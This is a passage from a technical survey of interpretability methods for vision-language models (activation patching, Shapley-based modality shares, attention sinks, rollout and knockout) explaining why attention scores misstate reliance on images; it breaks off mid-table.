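Activation patching tests whether the answer follows new visual content. It needs two images for which the same question has different correct answers, such as the ordinary yellow banana and the edited blue one in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026). The researcher runs the model on the blue banana and stores the model's internal vectors. During a run on the yellow banana, the researcher replaces the vectors at the image positions in one layer with the stored ones. If the model now answers "blue", the vectors at those positions still determined the answer at that layer.

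Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the result with a restoration score. It uses the model's probability for the answer that is correct for the other image. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be this probability when the model receives the original image, $p_{\text{other}}$ when it receives the other image, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ after patching. The score is:

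$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{orig}}}$$

Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.05 for the yellow banana, 0.85 for the blue one and 0.65 after patching. The restoration score is 0.60 divided by 0.80, or 0.75, which means patching raised the probability of "blue" three quarters of the way to its value for the blue banana.

In a model such as LLaVA, patching every image position before the first layer is the same as swapping the image. Patching those positions at deeper layers shows how far into the network the answer still depends on them. If patching them at layer 20 has no effect, any image information that affects the answer has already moved to later positions.

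The result also depends on which token positions are patched. Studies of text models often patch only the last position, but *Arbitration Failure* found that this does not work for vision-language models, because visual information is spread over many image tokens. Patching all the image tokens kept 97% to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA models but only 70% in Qwen2-VL. *V-SEAM* (2025) makes more specific edits, changing an object, one of its attributes or its relation to another object, which shows what kind of visual information a component carries.

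Patching combines vectors from two images, and the mixture itself might disrupt the model. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) includes two controls for this in a counting task, where it replaces the stored keys and values at the image positions. One control inserts keys and values recomputed from the same image, which should change nothing. The other uses an image in which an irrelevant object has a different colour but the correct count is the same. If the model's count changed anyway, the replacement itself would probably be the cause.

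Some studies use noise instead of a second image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time to its original state. This identifies components that can bring back the right answer. The model may depend on different components when the image is intact, so a second realistic image better shows which ones it normally uses.

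Patching also needs suitable questions. Salazar and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images, so their results don't cover the questions it gets wrong. Patching can also take a lot of compute, because every layer and position requires a separate run (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). For one image, patching each visual token of LLaVA-1.5-7B separately in every layer would take 18,432 runs, while patching all the visual tokens together in each layer would take 32.

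### Shapley values and MM-SHAP

Removing the whole image shows how much the model loses without it but, as *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) points out, obscures how the model combines the two kinds of input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by measuring the effect of adding each part of the input to every possible combination of the others. For an input with $p$ parts, *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the standard formula for part $j$:

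$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[\text{val}(S \cup \{j\}) - \text{val}(S)\right]$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of parts that excludes $j$. The term $\text{val}(S)$ is the model's output, such as the probability of its answer, when it receives only the parts in $S$. The fraction weights each set so that every order of adding the parts counts equally.

Suppose the input has two parts, a question and an image. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 with neither, 0.6 with the question alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the image raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. Adding the question raises it by 0.5 or 0.7, so its value is 0.6. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the image's share is 25%.

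MM-SHAP applies this to individual text tokens and image patches. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extend it to models that generate answers token by token. For each answer token, they compute a Shapley value for every input token and divide it by the sum of the absolute values. They average the results over the answer to get one value $\phi_j$ for each input token. The image's share is then:

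$$\text{V-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}$$

The text's share, T-SHAP, is the remainder. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers divide the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens, usually 36. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters on 100 questions from VQA, a set of free-form questions about photographs:

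| Model | Image share | Text share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 87% | 72% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 97% | 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 89% | 61% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 85% | 86% |

When the models explained their answers afterwards, the image's share rose to 37% for BakLLaVA but only to 17% for mPLUG-Owl3.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models depend mainly on text. But a high text share doesn't mean that a model answered from the text alone, because the question also specifies what to answer. Removing the word "colour" from "What colour is the car?" will probably change the answer, however much the model used the image.

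Redundancy in the image lowers the image's share further. Suppose a model can answer only if it has both words of a two-word question and at least one of two image patches, so either patch can replace the other. Adding a patch makes the answer possible only when both words come before both patches, which happens in one sixth of the possible orders. The image therefore gets 17% of the credit and the text 83%, although the model cannot answer without the image. The results of Lan and colleagues suggest that real images contain a lot of this redundancy, so the small image shares may understate how much these models need the image.

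Computing exact Shapley values is rarely practical. With 36 patches and 36 text tokens, there are about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ combinations. The usual approximation samples $2p + 1$ of them, where $p$ is the total number of patches and text tokens, which gives 145 samples here. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) samples 5,000 for video models and considers only multiple-choice questions, to measure the effect on the correct option. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that the guarantees of Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Sampling answers at random breaks this assumption, but using the probability of a fixed answer does not.

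### Choosing a method

The methods differ in cost, in the access they require and in what their results mean:

| Method | Cost per question | Access needed | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed input | One extra run per change, plus any editing | Inputs and answers | Whether the answer depends on what changed |
| Attention knockout | One extra run per set of blocked connections | Model internals | Whether the model can answer without those connections |
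| Activation patching | Two runs, plus one per patch, and a matched image | Model internals | Whether the answer follows the content at those positions |
| MM-SHAP | Usually over a hundred runs | Ability to mask tokens, and answer probabilities | Average share of the effect from image and text |

Of these methods, only changing the input works with nearly any commercial system. MM-SHAP takes the longest to run. For a related measure that computes Shapley values for both an answer and its explanation, Parcalabescu and Frank report about 7 minutes per example on one GPU, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

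Two of these methods can disagree even when the researcher applies both correctly. Salazar and colleagues found such a case when they asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name objects. They kept the original image tokens but replaced the text tokens' vectors in every layer with vectors from a run on an image of a different object. The model still named the original object in 100% of synthetic pictures and 97% of natural ones, so it was evidently identifying the object from the image tokens, not the text tokens.

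But when they used knockout to stop the last position from attending to the image tokens, accuracy did not fall. The text tokens also contained the object's identity, and the model used it once the direct connection was gone. They confirmed this by giving the model an image of pure noise and inserting text vectors from a run on the real image. The model named the object correctly in 100% of synthetic cases and 82% of natural ones.

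The patching result shows what the model does when both sources are available. To find out whether a 3D model relies more on the scene after training, a researcher should therefore replace the scene, or patch in vectors from a different one, and check whether the answer changes to match. The knockout result shows what the model can do when one source is missing, so knockout is more useful for deciding whether the model could do without a connection, for example to save computation.

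## Why a high score need not mean use

The attention score adds up attention weights, but a weight only sets how much of a token's value vector a head copies. That vector may be close to zero or nearly the same for every image, or later layers may not use it. In any of these cases, an image can get a high score but have little effect on the answer.

### Attention sinks

The attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so a head has to distribute all its weight even when the input contains nothing it responds to. Suppose a head responds to street signs, and all 576 visual tokens have a score of 0 because the image contains no sign. If the head could attend only to these tokens, the image would still get an attention mass of 1.

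In real models, most of this surplus weight goes to a few attention sinks, tokens that draw a large weight whatever their content. A sink lets an attention head copy almost nothing until something relevant appears. Suppose the system prompt contains a sink with a score of 10. The sink then gets 97% of the head's attention and the image less than 3%. If a sign with a score of 12 appears in the image, its token gets 88% and the sink's share falls to 12%.

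Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to make language models process very long texts. To save memory, they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. It fell to 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered, but the model needed some tokens in those positions. Without them, the attention weights on the remaining tokens grow to make up the difference, as they do after attention knockout.

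Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become attention sinks because every later position can attend to them. Sinks probably explain why the system prompt received 85% of the attention in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5, whose language model derives from Llama 2. A sink lowers the attention score if it is in the text and raises it if it is among the visual tokens.

### Sinks among the visual tokens

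*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B drew a lot of attention whichever word the model was processing. The same irrelevant patches stood out for "knife" and for "cup". The residual-stream vectors of these tokens had extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533, as does the vector of the start-of-text token, a well-known attention sink. Relevant visual tokens with high attention did not have these extreme values.

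Kang and colleagues use this to identify sinks. For a vector $x$ with $D$ entries, they calculate:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of an entry. A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20, meaning one of the two entries is at least 20 times that size. Visual sinks appear in layer 2 and persist until the last layer. On one set of photographs, 90.5% of visual sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all visual tokens, so location alone doesn't identify sinks.

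Kang and colleagues then used knockout to stop the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks. This barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on POPE, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a significant drop. The drop is surprising, since Lan and colleagues removed 75% of the same model's visual tokens at random and lost only about 3% on POPE. Kang and colleagues drew a new random set in every layer and acknowledge that this makes the comparison imperfect, but the result for the sinks doesn't depend on that comparison.

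Visual sinks may also contain little information about the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that they are almost identical across images, with a similarity above 0.95, even before the language model's first layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wang and colleagues found heads that attended to the end of the image sequence even when it contained only padding.

### Where the attention goes

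Blocking the visual sinks is harmless because the text sinks are still there to take the surplus weight, though removing the text sinks does cause harm. In an example from *VisiPruner* (2025), removing visual sinks with a total weight of 0.053 raised the weight on the text sinks by 0.051.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* explains why the two kinds of sink are interchangeable. Visual sinks have keys that point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so queries that attend strongly to one also attend strongly to the other. To test whether the key's direction causes this attention, the researchers gave the text sink's key to eight random visual tokens. The tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

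The researchers also removed the visual sinks by changing their keys in that one direction, but not their values. In Pixtral-12B, the largest share of within-image attention on any one visual token fell from 57% to at most 2%. The text sink's share of the question's total attention rose from 40% to 51%, and accuracy on questions about small details stayed at 50%. Across the four models with visual sinks and full attention in every layer, the text sink gained 10 to 21 percentage points and accuracy changed by at most three points.

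Most of the attention the text sink gained came from the image. A researcher comparing attention scores before and after the change would conclude that the models now relied less on the image, although their answers were almost the same.

### Redistributing the sinks' attention

Kang and colleagues treat the attention that sinks receive as a surplus that would be more useful elsewhere. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, selects heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image, and enough of that to visual tokens that are not sinks. In these heads, it moves 60% of the attention on text and image sinks to the non-sink visual tokens, in proportion to their existing weights.

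Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to text sinks, 0.10 to visual sinks, 0.30 to other visual tokens and 0.10 to other text. The method moves 0.36 from the sinks to the other visual tokens, which raises their share to 0.66. The visual sinks keep 0.04, so the total attention on the image rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method had these effects (in %):

| Benchmark | Original | After redistribution |
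|---|---|---|
| VQA | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| POPE | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| MMVP | 3.3 | 9.3 |

MMVP consists of pairs of images that the CLIP encoder has trouble telling apart. Kang and colleagues chose their settings using a tenth of the POPE questions and then tested on all of them, which may slightly inflate the gain on POPE. They did not use the other three benchmarks in the table for tuning. Redistributing attention in every head, instead of only the selected ones, left the model unable to answer at all, so the surplus weight evidently has a function in many heads, even if the sinks' content does not.

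*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found no such benefit in newer models. Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention to the relevant object by up to 2.6 times but left accuracy unchanged. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of choosing heads, so each result may be right for its own setting. The newer result is a reason not to infer reliance from attention, even when the extra attention goes to the relevant object.

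### High-attention tokens that carry information

Some tokens that look like sinks carry information about the image. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the sinks that arise in LLaVA's language model from a few tokens per image that already have very long vectors in the vision encoder. In the language model, these encoder sinks have extreme values in entries 982, 2494 and 3263, not in the two entries that Kang and colleagues check.

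Across 1,000 image-question pairs, encoder sinks received an average of 1.13% of the attention each, language-model sinks 1.27%, and other visual tokens 0.153%. These are probably shares of the attention within the image, because 576 tokens at 0.153% each would total 88%.

Attention alone would therefore hardly distinguish the two kinds of sink, but encoder sinks seem to summarize the image. When Luo and colleagues translated visual tokens into words for 300 pictures of cats, the encoder sinks were strongly associated with "cat", while the other tokens produced far fewer relevant words. The model did well on general questions about simple images when the encoder sinks were its only visual input, but it did better without them on detailed questions about complex images.

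This also complicates the redistribution results. Kang and colleagues' test would classify most encoder sinks as ordinary tokens. Because those tokens already had high weights, they would receive much of the redistributed attention, which may account for some of the improvement. However, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* disputes the premise, reporting that the language model largely disregards the encoder's sinks.

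Gemma 4 is another exception. In its sliding-window layers, the question tokens are often too far from the text sink to attend to it, and a few visual tokens serve as sinks instead. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of what attention adds in those layers. Editing their keys in Gemma-4-12B changed the model's output much more than the same edit did in Pixtral. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* concludes that Gemma 4 reads its sinks. But what it reads may not be specific to the image. The line breaks in Xiao and colleagues' experiment were also indispensable to the model, even though they carried no information about the text.

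### Small values cancel large weights

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a way to measure what a head copies from each token. A head multiplies the value vector of token $s$ by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream. If $f_s$ is the resulting vector, the contribution of token $s$ to position $t$ is the length, or norm, of the weighted vector:

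$$\left\| a_{t,s} f_s \right\| = a_{t,s} \left\| f_s \right\|$$

Suppose an answer token attends to a visual sink, a patch that shows the relevant object, and a word of the question:

| Token | Weight | Norm of $f_s$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual sink | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Relevant patch | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Question word | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |

The sink gets twelve times as much attention as the relevant patch but contributes less than a third as much. Suppose training raises the sink's weight to 0.70 and lowers the question word's to 0.25. The image's attention mass rises from 0.65 to 0.75, which could be read as a clear increase in reliance, but the sum of its contributions rises only from 0.26 to 0.27.

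Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an early language model that uses a special token to separate passages of text. The separator's transformed vectors were short where its attention weights were large, so attending to it usually added very little to the output. The rank correlation between weight and vector norm was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

They also tested the measure on a task with known answers. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions, so contributions were the better guide to which word the model was translating.

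Vision-language models show the same cancellation. In the four models whose keys the researchers edited in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, visual sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the norm of the attention output. Small value vectors may also explain why LEO did no worse when Zhang, Peng and colleagues masked its sinks.

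### Contributions that later layers don't use

A large contribution can still have no effect, because contributions are vectors and can cancel. If two patches contribute vectors of norm 0.20 in opposite directions, together they add nothing to the residual stream, although their norms add up to 0.40. Contributions from different heads can also cancel, so Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's vectors from all the heads in a layer before measuring the norm.

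Even after attention adds image information to the residual stream, a later head or feed-forward network may cancel it, or no later component may use it for this question. For example, a model could copy a car's colour into the residual stream while answering a question about how many doors the car has. In the ostrich example, probes could often recover the true number of legs from a model that then answered with the familiar number.

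In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tested at which layers the image still matters by setting the vectors of all visual tokens to zero, one layer at a time, in seven models. Zeroing them in the early layers sharply reduced accuracy on questions about images, but after about layer 18 to 20 it usually made little difference. Attention to the image in those later layers counts towards the score but can have contributed little to these answers.

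LLaVA-1.5 was an exception, because its accuracy fell again when the researchers zeroed the tokens at layer 29. A disturbance specific to that layer seems more likely than their explanation, a late "review" of the image. If the zeros carried forward, as they would in an ordinary run, zeroing the tokens at layer 25 would also have prevented a review at layer 29.

Song and colleagues also marked the relevant and irrelevant regions by hand for 1,000 questions about text in photographs. In LLaVA-1.5, the irrelevant regions continued to receive high attention through all 32 layers. This result is partly circular because the researchers had chosen those regions for their high attention, but *SAGE* (2026) found supporting evidence when it gave a model different prompts for the same image. Attention in the early and late layers tended to settle on the same regions each time, while attention in the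 middle layers changed with the prompt.

### Correcting the score

One correction is to exclude sinks from the attention mass. Kang and colleagues select heads by the share of each head's image attention that goes to non-sink tokens. Blocking the image in the selected heads lowered performance on POPE more than blocking it in random heads, and blocking it in the remaining heads had little effect. This suggests that attention outside the sinks is a better guide to which heads matter.

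Excluding the sinks requires identifying them first. Extreme values in the residual stream identify them in Pixtral and the Qwen3-based models but not reliably in Gemma 4. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, a randomly chosen sink had a longer residual-stream vector than a randomly chosen ordinary token only 25% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Similarity to the text sink's key identified the sinks in every model with visual sinks. Even after the sinks are excluded, some of their influence remains. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) found that other image and question tokens also have key components in the sink's direction, which affect how much attention each token gets.

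Weighting attention by the values avoids most of the detection problem. For layer $\ell$, the image's net contribution to position $t$ is:

$$c_t^{(\ell)} = \left\| \sum_{s \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{t,s}^{(\ell,h)} f_s^{(\ell,h)} \right\|$$

Sinks with small value vectors then add little to the score, while Gemma 4's sinks still count in full. Adding the vectors before taking the norm also accounts for cancellation within the layer. However, the measure still includes contributions that the image tokens make regardless of what the image shows. Subtracting the average contribution from other images would help. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a head's visual information with averages from 100 images.

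*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate correction, VTRACE, to Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. VTRACE starts from the weighted value vectors and subtracts the average for tokens of the same type, image or text. It then counts only the part of each vector that points in the same direction as the layer's total attention output. Finally, it adds up the paths by which a token can affect the answer through the model's written reasoning.

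To test the rankings, the researchers removed visual tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked how likely the model considered its original response. The likelihood falls faster when the ranking is good, so a lower score is better. On MMStar with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE scored 0.352, compared with 0.439 for Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. A corrected measure can therefore identify the important parts of an image better than attention alone.

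VTRACE uses masking rather than these internal signals to measure how much the image matters overall, because its uncorrected scores tended to rank text above the image. Yuan and colleagues mask the image, the text and then both, measure how much the log-probability of the response falls each time, and use Shapley values to calculate the image's share of the effect. This share, which comes from intervention, is the only number in VTRACE that corresponds to the attention score. They then rescale the visual tokens' scores to match it.

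## Why a low score need not mean neglect

An answer can depend on an image even if the answer tokens never attend to it, because the question tokens can copy information from the image and pass it on. The attention score leaves out this indirect route.

### Multiplying attention across layers

Suppose a two-layer model takes one visual token followed by one question token as input. In layer 1, the question token gives the visual token a weight of 0.6. In layer 2, the answer token gives a weight of 0.5 to the question token and 0.5 to itself. The answer token gives the visual token no weight in either layer, so the attention score is 0. But half of what the answer token copies in layer 2 comes from the question token, and 60% of what the question token copied in layer 1 came from the visual token, so the visual token's share by this two-step path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

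This calculation leaves out the residual stream. After layer 1, the question token's vector still contains its original content as well as what attention copied into it, so the image makes up less than 60% of the vector.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, extended this multiplication to whole models and made a rough allowance for the residual stream. Their measure, attention rollout, is:

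$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $W^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents what each position keeps from the layer before. The entry of $R$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the product of the weights along each path from token $s$ to position $t$, summed over all paths. The sum of the image columns in an answer row is the image's share over all paths. In the example, rollout halves both weights, so the image's share is 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.075.

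Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with attention in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout.

That model had no causal mask, however, and a causal mask strongly biases rollout toward early tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens can pass part of their share back to earlier ones in every layer. If the example's weights were the same in every layer, the image's share would rise from 7.5% after two layers to 80% after ten and over 99.9% after 32, only because the image comes first. In LLaVA the system prompt comes first, so the share would tend to collect there instead.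 Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

Attention sinks also distort rollout. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six language models and found that most of the total attention fell on a few unimportant tokens, with little difference between sentences. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a model that generates text about images, and much of the total fell on the last two image patches. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it can overstate the image's influence for the same reasons as the attention score. Blocking the indirect route is a more reliable test of whether a model needs it.

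### From image to question in LLaVA

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested both routes in four LLaVA models. They used 5,525 questions of six types from GQA and analysed only those that the model answered correctly. They applied attention knockout to nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

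In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the last position of the prompt from attending to the image made almost no difference for five of the six question types and had a slight effect on the sixth, open questions about an attribute, such as which part of the image a dog is in. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability of the answer much more, by about 60% on average when the block covered the first few layers and by about 21% for four of the question types when it was around layer 10. In the middle layers, blocking the last position from attending to the question also lowered the probability, by up to about 30% for questions such as whether a door is made of wood or metal.

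The researchers then separated the patches showing the objects in the question from the rest of the image. Blocking the rest of the image caused most of the early drop, and blocking the relevant objects caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and then information about specific objects.

The evidence for the second stage is stronger. LLaVA's early layers give the image a lot of attention, so blocking that attention greatly amplifies the remaining weights, and this disturbance may cause part of the 60% drop. The disturbance is less likely to explain a drop that depends mainly on the patches showing the relevant objects. The near-zero effect of blocking the last position is also less conclusive than it seems, because that position could still attend to the image in the other 31 layers.

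### Descriptions without direct attention to the image

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, removed this gap by blocking attention in every layer. They asked InternVL2-76B, a large open model, to describe 80 photographs. Another language model then compared the objects in each normal description with those in the description under knockout, giving an F1 score that falls when objects are omitted or invented. Even descriptions that knockout barely affected scored only about 0.8, because what counts as a separate object is often ambiguous.

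When the generated tokens could not attend to the image, the attention score was exactly zero and F1 fell to 0.4. The descriptions still named many of the main objects, including a pigeon, a person in sunglasses and a black cat in a sink, but they missed a bagel and a tube of toothpaste and called a white cap black.

When the tokens of the prompt "describe the image" could not attend to the image, F1 fell to zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to all of it. In the published examples, the model replied that it could not describe images. The model may rely on the prompt tokens to detect whether there is an image, and refuse when they carry no information about one, so the zero doesn't show that the generated tokens got no information from attending to the image directly.

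Kaduri and colleagues also tested how much the prompt tokens contain. They kept the internal vectors of the prompt after the model had processed it with the image, and then asked new yes-or-no questions about the image. Accuracy across ten kinds of question was:

| What the model could attend to | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 84.8 |
| Prompt tokens only | 61.0 |
| 2% of image tokens only | 62.4 |
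| Prompt tokens and 2% of image tokens | 77.2 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the prompt tokens alone were only modestly useful. They were much more useful when combined with the image tokens that received the most attention, which suggests that the two sets of tokens contained different information. The prompt was also generic, and the tokens of a specific question could collect information more relevant to its answer.

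### Different routes for different tasks

Earlier patching results showed that Qwen3-VL-4B normally names objects by the direct route and can use the indirect route as a backup. Salazar and colleagues repeated their tests on two other tasks: saying where one object is relative to another, and saying where a single object is in the image. As before, patching made the text tokens carry information from a different image than the image tokens did. The table also gives the results of knockout in all layers:

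| Task | Images | Answers that followed the text tokens (%) | Accuracy change, last position blocked from image (points) | Accuracy change, other text blocked from image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object | Natural | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position | Synthetic | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position | Natural | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
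| Position in image | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position in image | Natural | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For relative position, the model's answer nearly always followed the text tokens. Patching one layer at a time showed that the image tokens determined the answer in early layers but had no effect after the middle of the model. By then, the relevant information had moved to the text tokens. Any later attention from the last position to the image still counts towards the attention score, but it did not determine these answers.

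The model needed the images for this task, since its accuracy on natural images was 85.1% with the image and 26.4% without it. A low attention score on such questions would therefore not rule out heavy reliance on the image, and a higher score on object naming would not show that the model relied on the image more for that task.

The route can also change within a task. To report a single object's position, the model used the direct route on simple synthetic pictures and mostly the indirect route on natural ones. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may first have to find the object in a cluttered photograph. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the indirect route, although accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the prompt without changing the task or the answer format did not change the route.

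### Tracing a safety judgement

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about whether an action is safe. It uses 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region. In one pair, for example, a traffic light turns red. The model has to answer "Yes" if the requested action is safe in the situation shown and "No" if it isn't.

For each image, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No", using the scores it gives the two words before the final softmax. The difference in this preference between the two images shows how much the edited region affected the judgement. They then measured how much of this difference remained under knockout in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using the pairs each model had judged correctly.

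Blocking the last input token from attending to any visual token left at least 92% of the difference, even when the block covered every layer. Blocking the text after the image from attending to the visual tokens left only 24% to 56% of it, although this block covered just four to eight neighbouring layers. The models therefore hardly needed the last token to attend directly to the visual tokens.

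Activation patching suggests that the models also used the indirect route in normal operation. The researchers took the vectors of the text that followed the safe image and inserted them into the run on the unsafe image. The text was the same in both runs, so the vectors differed only because of the image. At the most effective layer, patching moved the probability of "Yes" an average of 59% to 94% of the way to its value for the safe image, depending on the model.

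The models' mistakes show that attention to the image can matter even where the attention score doesn't measure it. The three models judged an unsafe image to be safe in 78 cases. In 61 of them, the model correctly answered a separate question about the hazard, such as whether the traffic light was red. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues examined 59 of these 61 cases and found that the visual tokens in the edited region registered the hazard as strongly as usual. But the vectors of the text after the image shifted only 9% to 20% as much as in correctly judged pairs, and this text also attended less to the edited region.

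The researchers then strengthened the attention from the text after the image to the visual tokens that pushed most strongly towards a judgement of "unsafe". This corrected 32 of the 59 mistakes. The alternatives they tried, including strengthening attention to all visual tokens or to random ones, corrected at most 18. The strengthened attention was in the rows of the text before the answer, which the attention score leaves out.

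### Direct and step-by-step answers

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues tested how a model's reliance on the image changes as it writes its answer. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, to count coloured shapes in synthetic scenes or objects in photographs. The model either gave the number directly or first reasoned step by step in at most 120 words. They blocked attention to the image from the question tokens and, separately, from the answer side, meaning the answer tokens and the template tokens just before them.

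The direct answers depended on the question tokens' attention to the image. Blocking this attention lowered accuracy if the block started before about layer 44 in the synthetic scenes and layer 24 in the photographs. Blocking attention to the image from the template or answer tokens caused no measurable drop at any starting layer. The model could therefore give direct answers with an attention score of zero without losing accuracy, because the question tokens had already taken in the necessary image information.

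Step-by-step answers did lose accuracy when the researchers blocked the answer tokens from attending to the image. On one set of 50 synthetic scenes, blocking from the start lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points, depending on the run settings. When the block began after 32 tokens, the loss was about two thirds as large as when it began after one token. When it began after 64, the loss was small. On the photographs, the loss had already faded when the block began after 32 tokens.

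The instruction to reason did not itself cause the difference. When the researchers kept that instruction but made the model start its reply with "Answer:", blocking the answer side did not hurt performance. Attending to the image for longer also did not make the model more accurate on the photographs, where step-by-step answers were no better than direct ones.

### Writing down the required information

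Osaka and colleagues also tested whether the model stops needing the image once the relevant information is in the text. They showed it scenes with four quadrants and asked which quadrant contained, for example, the only red triangle. They then supplied the correct answer and asked how many blue objects were in the same quadrant.

If the supplied reply also listed the colours and shapes of the objects in that quadrant, blocking the image while the model answered the second question had almost no effect. A reply of the same length that listed only the shapes did not have this benefit, so the benefit came from the colours rather than the amount of text.

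A similar pattern appeared as the model wrote its step-by-step answers. In each answer, the researchers identified the point just before the model first wrote one of the required colours and the point just after it had written enough to determine the count. Blocking the image from the earlier point onward lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while blocking it from the later point onward had no effect. When the question tokens also could not attend to the image, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points.

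To check whether the loss came only from disruption, the researchers patched in image keys and values from a scene with a different correct count. This made the model more likely to give the new count if they did it before the model had written the colours, but not afterwards. This is good evidence that the model was still using the image before it wrote the colours.

It doesn't show that writing the colours ended the dependence, because the later point also comes further into the answer, when the model may already have settled on a count. These before-and-after results cover only Qwen2.5-VL-32B on synthetic scenes. The contrast between direct and step-by-step answers also appeared in InternVL3-14B.

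The written text was not the only source of visual information. In another test, the researchers replayed the first 64 tokens of an answer and then blocked the answer side from attending to the image. They did this once with the question tokens able to attend to the image and once without:

| Origin of the 64 tokens | Question attends to image in replay | Accuracy without later block (%) | Accuracy with later block (%) | Loss (points) |
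|---|---|---|---|---|
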